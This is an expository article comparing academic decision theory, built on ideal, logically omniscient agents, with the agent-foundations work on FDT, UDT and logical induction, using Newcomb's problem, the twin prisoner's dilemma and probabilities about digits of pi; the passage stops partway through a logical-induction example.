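# Ideal agents and embedded, logically uncertain agents in decision theory

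## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and the two research communities

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Academic decision theorists usually study an ideal agent, which has coherent probabilities and preferences, unlimited computing power, and certainty about every truth of logic and mathematics. It is uncertain only about contingent matters, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Since about 2009, another group of researchers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has studied agents that are part of the world they act on, have limited computing power, and may meet other agents who can model them. The two groups give different answers to several well-known puzzles, and they argue most about Newcomb's problem.

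### Acts, states and the meaning of "if"

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and an outcome for each pairing of an act with a state. The agent has a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which measures how good the agent takes that outcome to be. The traditional recipe, as given in the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to lay the problem out as a matrix, compute each act's expected utility, and choose an act whose expected utility is highest. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding state.

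This gets harder when the probability of a state depends on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. He needs the probability that he passes *if* he studies, and the main decision theories differ over what that "if" means.

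Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. Writing *a* for an act, *s* for a state, P for the agent's probabilities and u for its utilities, and summing over all the states, the rule is to maximize

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

In effect, the agent asks how good it would be to learn that it had done *a*. Since P(s | a) is P(s and a) divided by P(a), the formula is defined only for acts to which the agent assigns positive probability.

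Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph of the world, with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate *a*, it sets the act to *a*, cuts the arrows leading into the act, and recalculates the probabilities of the act's direct and indirect effects, leaving all other probabilities unchanged. Some older formulations don't use graphs. In one of them, the philosopher David Lewis divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, his formula is U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K). The versions agree in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

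Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should regard its choice as the output of a mathematical function, namely the decision procedure it is running, and ask which output of that function would turn out best:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Here G is a graph with logical as well as causal connections, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the procedure when it runs on the agent's own probabilities and graph. The formula looks almost the same as CDT's, but the intervention is on the procedure instead of the physical act, so anything else that depends on the procedure's output changes along with the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet if both work properly and one displays 7336, so does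 the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and summarize it as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

If a function returns "one-box" on a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, so an agent who wonders what would happen if the function returned "two-box" on that input is supposing something impossible. Such a supposition is a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of them. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph G as given and concede that constructing it is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

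Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to a post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In the later form described in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses a policy, which is a function from possible observations to acts. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities it held before observing anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. CDT and EDT agents instead pick the best act under their updated probabilities, which can lead them to do things they would earlier have paid to rule out.

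### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

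| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose utility is proportional to money. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full given that she one-boxes, and 1% likely given that she two-boxes.

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

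So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 as EDT's figure for one-boxing, which must be a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same calculation for FDT.) The predictor could be much less accurate than this, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

A CDT agent's choice cannot now affect what is in the box, so she uses the same probability *p* that it is full when calculating the expected utility of each option.

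One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of *p*. If she thinks the box is almost certainly empty, say *p* = 0.01, she expects $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. If she thinks it is almost certainly full, say *p* = 0.99, she expects $990,000 and $991,000. This is a dominance argument, because she does better by taking both boxes whether the box is full or empty.

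Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers get rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that someone in it should still take the extra thousand. They can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, and still hold that the act itself is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this holds even if the predictor is perfectly reliable, because the one-boxer who gets a million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent reasons, and that any agent is free to perform that act. Both sides agree that one-boxers end up with more money, so comparing winnings settles the dispute only if one already accepts that winnings are the test of a rational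 act.

Under FDT, the agent one-boxes. In her graph, one arrow runs from the output of her decision procedure to her act. Another runs from that output to the prediction, because the predictor made it by modelling the procedure. When the agent supposes that the procedure outputs "one-box", both the act and the prediction change to match, and the box is full with probability 0.99. When she supposes that it outputs "two-box", the probability is 0.01. The expected utilities are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as they were for EDT.

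Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this agent should not switch to taking both boxes once her reasoning has made her nearly sure the box is full. To evaluate two-boxing, she must again suppose that her procedure outputs "two-box", and under that supposition the box is probably empty. Her confidence that it is full depends on the procedure outputting "one-box".

EDT and FDT agree on the numbers here but not in general. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion gives people a taste for smoking and also causes a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. On the usual reading of EDT, the agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because the lesion does not depend on the choice under either theory's notion of dependence. Some refined versions of EDT also recommend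 smoking, but the same refinements lead the agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. FDT does not recommend one-boxing against every reliable predictor. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and the predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her decision procedure.

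### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The other standard example is a one-off prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, which needs no predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Each agent knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair.

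| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The copy is in another room, so nothing the agent does affects it causally. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, a CDT agent values cooperation at 2p and defection at 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. She therefore defects whatever *p* is, as does her copy, and each gets 1. An FDT agent recognizes that the same procedure produces both choices. She gets 2 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so she cooperates. Provided she is not already certain of what she will do, an EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperating would be conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates.

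Lewis observed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in the role of the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares show the similarity by using the same payoffs. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The copy need not be perfect either. If the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, the conditional expectations in the table above are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

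The case with a copy makes the dispute clearer, because a copy only does what the agent does and so can hardly be accused of rewarding irrationality. A CDT agent compares cases in which the copy's choice stays fixed while her own varies, but it is logically impossible for two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs to choose differently. Soares and Fallenstein regard this comparison as a plain error, while causal decision theorists regard it as the right way to ask what an act would achieve.

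### Who the two communities are

The academic tradition runs from Leonard Savage, whose framework of acts, states and outcomes is the basis of the one above, through Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, to Lewis and James Joyce. Its members place great weight on representation theorems, which prove that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. In 1999 Joyce proved a very general one, which yields either the causal or the evidential theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

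The other community works on agent foundations, the theory of idealized and embedded reasoning agents. Its best-known members include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Wei Dai. Much of its work first appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009 (*Timeline of decision theory*), and some in MIRI's technical reports. The motive was partly practical, as Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what it would mean for a highly capable artificial system to make good decisions. They thought that anyone unable to define the best decision in principle was probably not ready to build heuristics for finding it in practice. The community is interested in copies and in predictors that can read source code because an agent that is a program can encounter both.

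The two communities overlap. Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, defended FDT with Soares in the *Journal of Philosophy*. MIRI had announced an earlier version of their paper in *New paper* (2017), where it called FDT its own proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) mentions FDT simply as one of the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem. But the communities still regard FDT differently. The philosopher William MacAskill opens *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by remarking that many in the rationality community take it very seriously while academic decision theorists do not. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his reasons for thinking the theory mistaken in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

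### Coins and digits of pi

One possible source of the gap is what each side allows its agents not to know. Suppose someone offers a bet on a coin that has landed out of sight, and another on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even. Most people would put the chance of winning either bet at about one half. Logic does not determine how the coin fell, so one has to look to find out. The digit, however, follows from the definition of pi, and someone with enough time and paper could work it out without observing anything else. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) uses this digit to distinguish empirical uncertainty, which is about contingent facts, from logical uncertainty, which one can reduce by thinking alone.

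Logical uncertainty covers far more than arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. On that definition, an agent could be certain of a complete mathematical description of her universe and still be unsure of nearly everything that happens in it. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a reasoner whose probabilities respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts, so an ideal agent already knows all of them.

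If the agent in Newcomb's problem is a deterministic program, whether it outputs "one-box" on a given input is a logical fact, like the digit of pi. An agent that knew its own program, its input and every logical truth would know its choice before it started to deliberate. Dai's post assumed instead that the agent cannot be certain what follows from its choices "because you're not logically omniscient", and left the treatment of that uncertainty as an open problem.

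No real agent satisfies the academic idealizations, which raises the question of whether they are justified. A separate question is whether they explain why the two communities disagree, or whether the disagreement would survive if both sides were discussing the same kind of agent. There is some reason to doubt that the idealizations explain it. Academic philosophers have argued among themselves over Newcomb's problem for decades, with Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich among those in favour of one-boxing, and none of the calculations above relied on the agent's ignorance of logic.

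## What the standard theory assumes about its agents

Standard decision theories require agents to know mathematics, though none states this as a postulate. The requirement follows from the probability axioms in a few lines.

### From the axioms to the digits of pi

Let Ω be the set of states the world might be in. Each sentence A corresponds to the set of states in which A is true. The agent's probability function P must satisfy three axioms.

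1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. If no state makes both A and B true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The derivation also relies on every state being logically possible, an assumption decision theorists seldom mention. A logical truth is then true in every state, so its set is Ω, and its probability is 1 by axiom 2.

Now suppose that A entails B. Every state in which A is true is a state in which B is true too, so the states where B is true divide into those where A is true and those where it is false. By axioms 3 and 1,

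P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

It follows that an agent who is certain of A must be certain of everything A entails, and that sentences which entail each other must have the same probability. Some authors assign probabilities directly to sentences, without any states. They need an axiom that every logical truth has probability 1, which makes the assumption explicit.

Let E be the sentence that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even. Arithmetic and the definition of pi determine whether E is true, so the probability axioms require an agent who is certain of both to give E probability 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. The axioms rule out any value in between, such as 0.5 or 0.99, but don't give her a way to find out whether 1 or 0 is correct. If she answers "one half" because she knows she hasn't checked, she violates the axioms, even though she could have satisfied them with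 a lucky guess made in total confidence.

Coherence does not require certainty about every mathematical truth. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent list of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could generate, leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided. Coherence permits probabilities between 0 and 1 for those sentences. The standard theory stipulates that the ideal agent is certain of every mathematical truth, so the agent knows more than coherence requires, though not about the digits of pi, where coherence already requires certainty.

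Logicians who study knowledge have the same difficulty. In their usual models an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so she knows every tautology and every consequence of what she knows. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways of avoiding this result.

### The betting argument

A common argument for obeying the probability axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent's probability for a sentence is the price she considers fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so she will buy or sell at that price.

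Suppose A entails B, but an agent prices a ticket that pays $1 if A is true at 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if B is true at 40 cents. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, leaving her 20 cents down. If A is true, so is B, and the two payouts cancel. If only B is true, she owes another dollar, and if neither is true, no more money changes hands. She loses at least 20 cents in every possible state.

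With E, the argument needs only one ticket, which she prices at 50 cents. If the digit is even, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her and she pays out $1. If the digit is odd, he sells it to her and it pays nothing. Either way, she has accepted a bet that loses 50 cents in every logically possible state.

But the bookmaker has to compute the digit to know which side to take. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can also take money without risk from someone offering even odds on it, and nobody thinks she was irrational to offer them. A defender of the argument will reply that the coin could have landed the other way, in which case she would have won, whereas no possible state has a different digit of pi. That is true, but the defender is counting only logically possible states as ways things might turn out, and an agent who hasn't done the calculation cannot tell which states those are.

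Whether the argument works therefore depends on what "sure loss" means. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, cites Ian Hacking and notes that violating the axioms and being open to a sure loss do not always coincide, depending on how one defines the loss. If a sure loss is a loss in every logically possible state, the argument works, but it presupposes the standard of logical perfection that it was meant to justify. If it is a loss that the agent could foresee from what she has worked out so far, pricing E at 50 cents does not expose her to one. The argument does show that somebody who knew more arithmetic could profit from her price, but it is much less clear that she has reasoned badly.

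The case of A and B seems to support the argument better only because most people imagine that A obviously entails B. If the shortest proof of the entailment were a thousand pages long, the agent's prices for A and B would be no easier to fault than her price for E.

### Savage's remarks

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Leonard Savage sets out a theory of a "highly idealized" person whose behaviour is logical. He concedes in a footnote that this assumption is substantial, since "such a person cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", those that can in principle be proved or disproved. Savage took this as a reason to think that the theory the mathematician George Polya planned, of the probability of mathematical conjectures, could not become truly formal. He added that Bruno de Finetti, whose work was the source of his own view of probability,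 seemed more optimistic.

The next page of the book is somewhat at odds with that footnote. There Savage lists things a person might be uncertain about, including whether an egg is rotten, yesterday's temperature in Chicago, and the complete decimal expansion of pi. He calls the last example "a little anomalous", because the person could in principle settle any question about pi by thinking hard enough.

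Savage returned to pi when he explained what the theory was for. Anyone who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply would have no need to study mathematics, and could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Real people are not like this, so logic describes their thinking only crudely. Savage thought logic was mainly valuable as a set of criteria that people can use to detect inconsistencies in their beliefs "with sufficient trouble". He wanted to use his own postulates in the same way, "to police my own decisions for consistency". On this view, a person who gives E probability one half has an inconsistency in her beliefs that she has not yet found.

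In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage considered a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, he wrote, that person would need to compute the digit, though this would "really be wasteful" if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking quotes the passage at the start of his reply and comments that the problem is entirely general and also concerns logical consequence.

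A paradox might arise when an agent uses the theory to decide whether complying with it is worth the effort. Suppose someone offers her $1 for correctly saying whether the digit is even or odd. A guess is worth 50 cents to her and a computed answer $1, so she should spend no more than 50 cents' worth of effort on computing it. But this calculation gives E a probability of one half, which the theory forbids. With the probability the theory requires, she would already be certain of the right answer, and computing it would be worth nothing to her. She therefore can't use the theory as it stands to make this decision.

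### What a space of states already contains

In Savage's framework, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. Suppose the digit is even, so E is true. Then a ticket that pays $1 if E is true and a gift of $1 have the same consequence in every logically possible state. The agent can't prefer the gift, because the ticket and the gift are the same act. Her knowledge of E is built into the description of the problem before she has any probabilities.

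Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, avoid this by starting from bets on statements. People usually encounter uncertainty in words, such as the terms of a contract or an insurance policy. To turn these into a state space, a theorist has to decide which statements are true in which states, and ordinarily does so by the rules of logic. In the 2021 version, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin accept that this is harmless if the agent is logically omniscient. Otherwise, they argue, it places "tacit restrictions" on how she can understand the statements, and therefore on the mistakes she can make.

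The implications an agent perceives can be defined by how she bets. She perceives that one statement implies another if, when she already wins a bet if the second is true, she sees no value in also winning if the first is true. An experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates how people can fail to perceive an implication. Subjects read a description of Linda, a former philosophy student with strong views on social justice. Eighty-five per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first entails the second.

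Suppose a subject assigns probability 3/4 to Linda being a feminist, 1/2 to her being a feminist bank teller, and 1/4 to her being a bank teller. No probability function over logically possible states fits these numbers. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin represent them using three states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

| Statement | State 1 (1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
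| Feminist | true | true | false | 3/4 |
| Bank teller | false | true | false | 1/4 |
| Feminist bank teller | false | true | true | 1/2 |

The probabilities add up correctly, but in state 3 Linda is a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. Another model keeps every state logically possible but lets the subject's weights break the addition rule. Both models fit the same judgements, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, for a large class of behaviour, one can always replace a failure of logic with a failure of probability. So we may not be able to tell from a subject's bets which kind of mistake she is making.

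An agent can miss an implication and still be coherent. In a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, a subject and two computers voted on whether a ball was red or blue, and the subject won money if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. If it was red, they always voted red, and if it was blue, they sometimes voted blue and sometimes red. The subject's vote could matter only when the computers disagreed, and they could disagree only when the ball was blue, so she could never do worse by voting blue. After 40 rounds, 80% of subjects were still not voting this way. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe a subject whose set of states includes one in which the ball is red and her vote decides the outcome. The rules exclude that state, but her probabilities over her own set of states are coherent.

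An agent could be coherent about pi in the same way if her states included some in which the digit is even and others in which it is odd. The mathematics of Savage's theory allows such states, because his postulates apply to any suitable set of states, whatever the states represent. He rules them out by assuming that the person is logical. Some theories of agents who are not logically omniscient include them.

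The standard framework also cannot represent working something out. An agent learns by discarding states that her evidence contradicts. When a subject realizes that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, or computes a digit of pi, she has observed nothing and need not discard any state. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model this by keeping her states and changing which statements are true in them.

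Some limits on an agent's thinking do not cause this problem. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) considers a patient who gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to diseases A, B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that tests have excluded one of them. He can split C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then discard the excluded one. His new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. He had drawn too few distinctions among possible states, and he can fix this by drawing more. An agent who is uncertain about a digit of pi cannot do the same, because that digit is the same in every logically possible state.

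A theory can also derive states from the agent's preferences instead of taking them as given. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the agent chooses between programs. A theorem shows that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are sets of states and outcomes, a probability and a utility function for which she maximizes expected utility.

### Four separate idealizations

Besides knowing logic, the ideal agent usually has unlimited computing power, knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, and is separate from the world she acts on. An agent can have any one of these four properties without the other three, though people often speak as if they came together.

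A simple controller in a weather station can be logically omniscient. Suppose it assigns probabilities to rain, to wind, and to every sentence that can be built from these with "and", "or" and "not". There are only sixteen such sentences up to logical equivalence, so a cheap chip can keep the probabilities coherent. The controller is then certain of every logical truth it can express, even though it has very little computing power, has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and is itself exposed to the weather.

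Savage relied on a similar restriction to small problems. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose one plan for her whole life, considering every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He therefore applied the theory to "small worlds" that leave out most distinctions, though he could give no general rule for choosing them.

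Unlimited computation does not make an agent logically omniscient. A machine with endless time and memory could eventually compute any given digit of pi, but at every moment there would be digits it had not reached. Nor can any program determine, for every program, whether it will halt. The machine also need not keep any record of its own degrees of belief, and an engineer might read its code and predict what it will do.

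An example of Savage's shows that a person can know his own beliefs without being ideal in other ways. The person considers all thirty-two sequences of five coin tosses equally probable, but he also thinks four or five heads more probable than heads on both of the first two tosses. He knows exactly what he believes, but his beliefs conflict, because if the sequences are equally probable, four or five heads has probability 6/32 and heads on the first two tosses has probability 8/32. His capacity for arithmetic is ordinary, and other people can often guess what he will do.

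Logical omniscience does not give an agent self-knowledge, because what she believes is a contingent fact about her. Roush treats a belief as a disposition to act. On this view, a manager who sincerely denies having any racial bias but favours some job applicants because of their names is wrong about her own beliefs. Roush argues that even such gross errors need not expose her to a sure loss, provided she follows a suitable principle linking her beliefs to her beliefs about those beliefs. So a logically omniscient agent might be unable to predict her own choice if she did not know what program she was running.

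A simple program that steers a character through a simulated maze is separate from its environment, because the computer running it is not in the maze. The program receives images from the maze and sends back moves, and nothing in the maze can inspect or copy it. The program may still be slow, lack most mathematical knowledge, and have no representation of its own goals.

The table shows which of these idealizations the three main academic theories require. Richard Jeffrey's and James Joyce's theories both assign probabilities to propositions and treat logically equivalent sentences as expressing the same proposition.

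| Idealization | Savage | Jeffrey | Joyce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical omniscience | Required, if all states are logically possible | Required | Required |
| Unlimited computation | Customary | Customary | Customary |
| Knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires | Customary | Customary | Customary |
| Separation from the world | Customary; acts are functions on states | Customary; acts are propositions | Customary; acts are propositions |

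Computation counts as customary because the postulates of all three theories concern what the agent prefers, not how she arrives at those preferences. A physical agent with opinions on a wide enough range of subjects could hardly satisfy the postulates without enormous computing power, but that need comes from her being physical, not from the postulates themselves. The entries on separation record only that no postulate mentions it. It is harder to say whether treating acts as functions on states brings in a boundary indirectly.

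It is less clear whether Savage's theory assumes self-knowledge. He wanted a person's choices, not her introspection, to determine what she prefers, so she can have preferences she is unaware of. But he also complained that his postulates implied he could determine, to any degree of accuracy, his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat, when he could do so only roughly. Strictly, they imply only that he has such a probability. Roush nevertheless counts him among those who think a rational person must know her own beliefs. An agent can satisfy his postulates without that knowledge, but someone who wants to use them to check her decisions has to know what she would decide.

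## Probabilities for agents who do not know every logical truth

Suppose two people have no idea whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even. One assigns a probability of 0.5 to its being even, and the other assigns 0.97 for no reason. Both violate the probability axioms, but the first is clearly the better reasoner. A theory for agents with limited logical knowledge should explain why. Dropping the axioms doesn't explain it, because without them any number is as good as any other.

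The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that a person makes in limited time and may change by thinking further. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we should not expect such estimates to obey the probability axioms, because making them obey also takes computation.

### Weaker rules of coherence

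Hacking's reply to Savage, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), keeps the betting argument but changes what counts as possible. He treats a state as possible for a person unless she knows that it does not obtain, and he does not assume that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. She might know A and know that if A then B, but not know B because she has never combined them. Her probabilities have to respect only the logical relations she knows about, so she may give A a higher probability than B until she notices that A entails B, and she may price a bet on the digit at 50 cents until she computes it.

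Hacking's rules constrain her very little. She knows that a digit has only one value, so she can't give each of the ten possible values a probability of one half. But she could give 91% to a remote digit being a 7 and 1% to each of the other values without breaking the rules. *Logical Induction* makes this objection to all proposals that merely suspend a constraint until someone proves the relevant entailment, since they don't settle what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

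Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) allows logical ignorance for a different reason, to address a puzzle raised by the philosopher Clark Glymour. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the shift, and the shift looks like strong evidence for his theory. But an agent who is already certain of the shift learns nothing by conditioning on it. According to Garber, Einstein instead learned that his theory entails the shift.

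To model this, Garber adds a new sentence to the agent's language for each pair A and B, meaning "A entails B". He treats it as an elementary sentence, like "it is raining", so that the agent can be uncertain of it. One condition connects it to its meaning:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

An agent who becomes certain of A and of the entailment must therefore become certain of B. As an invented example, suppose Einstein gives his theory a probability of 0.2. He thinks the theory is 60% likely to entail the shift if the theory is true, and 30% likely if it is false. His probability for the entailment is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. When he discovers the entailment, his probability for the theory rises to 0.12/0.36, or one third.

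The theory's probability rises only if he thinks the entailment is more likely given that the theory is true. Garber's condition does not require him to think this, so Garber shows that a logical discovery can support a theory, but not that it must. Garber's agent also still knows all the logic of "and", "or" and "not". This is a demanding assumption, because every known general method of checking statements built from these words can take exponentially long.

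In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman makes an agent's probabilities relative to a limited stock of sentences and a limited ability to draw conclusions from them, instead of giving the agent one probability function that covers everything. The probabilities need to be coherent only within those limits. Suppose someone has to bet on whether a certain 100-digit number is prime. If she knows only that roughly one number in 230 of that size is prime, she might use that as her probability. If she then sees from the last digit that neither 2 nor 5 divides the number, the probability rises to about one in 92. With a good primality test and a computer, she could be nearly certain either way. Each probability is reasonable relative to what she had worked out, but somebody still has to choose which sentences and deductions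 to include, just as Savage had to choose his small worlds.

Richard Pettigrew developed Hacking's idea in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021). On his account, an agent's probabilities are acceptable if they are a weighted average of the truth values in the states that are possible for her, which need not be logically possible. Pettigrew adds rules for changing one's probabilities after learning a logical fact, and explains when logical ignorance is irrational. He argues that ideal agents ought to be logically omniscient, and does not think his account refutes the standard theory. On his view, a person can be right to assign probability 0.5 to a logical claim even when an ideal agent would be wrong to do so.

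These proposals allow a probability of one half. There is still no general standard that a computer could meet in practice and by which 10% is a better probability than 91% for a remote digit being 7.

### The logical induction criterion

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from MIRI, listed logical uncertainty among four topics for research on reliable artificial agents. Two years later, *Logical Induction* proposed a standard based on the betting argument. The usual argument allows any possible bookmaker, including one who has already computed the digit, but the new standard allows only bookmakers who can work out their bets quickly.

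As in the usual argument, a contract on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which she will buy or sell it. Here she sets new prices every day, while a slow process of deduction lists theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can use these theorems, but she has to price many contracts long before the process reaches their sentences.

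A trader is a strategy that turns the prices up to and including today's into an order to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues note that other definitions of efficiency would also work.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices, because of sentences like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". This sentence is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, but false and worth selling otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the reasoner with no safe price. If the trader's orders change gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

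Some contracts never pay out, since the deduction never proves or refutes them, so it isn't obvious how to measure a trader's gains. The solution is to consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far. Let V(n, w) be the value on day n of the trader's cash and contracts if w is the correct assignment. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

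{V(n, w) : n is any day, and w is consistent with the theorems published by day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

The simplest case is a reasoner who always prices a $1 contract on "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If a trader buys one contract a day, its possible losses stop growing once the deductive process proves the theorem, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit when none of its contracts can be decided. Suppose the deductive process can prove "A or B" but can never prove or refute A or B separately. Ten contracts on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process proves "A or B", they are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment of truth values.

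*Logical Induction* proves that logical inductors exist by describing a program that computes the prices. The program lists all the efficiently computable traders, considers more of them each day, limits their budgets, and adds up their orders, with less weight for traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true. The search always succeeds because the orders vary continuously with the prices. No trader on the list can exploit these prices, because the combination could then exploit them too, and the prices are chosen to prevent that.

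### Pricing the digits of pi

Suppose contract n pays $1 if the digit of pi in position 2ⁿ is a 7. The contract is quick to write down, but by day 50 the digit is past the quadrillionth place, and no known method could compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n. Suppose also that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient rule can pick out contracts on which 7s are more or less common.

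Suppose the reasoner always prices the current day's contract at 15 cents. A trader can sell her 1,000 of them over time and pay out on about 100.

1,000 × $0.15 − 100 × $1 = $50

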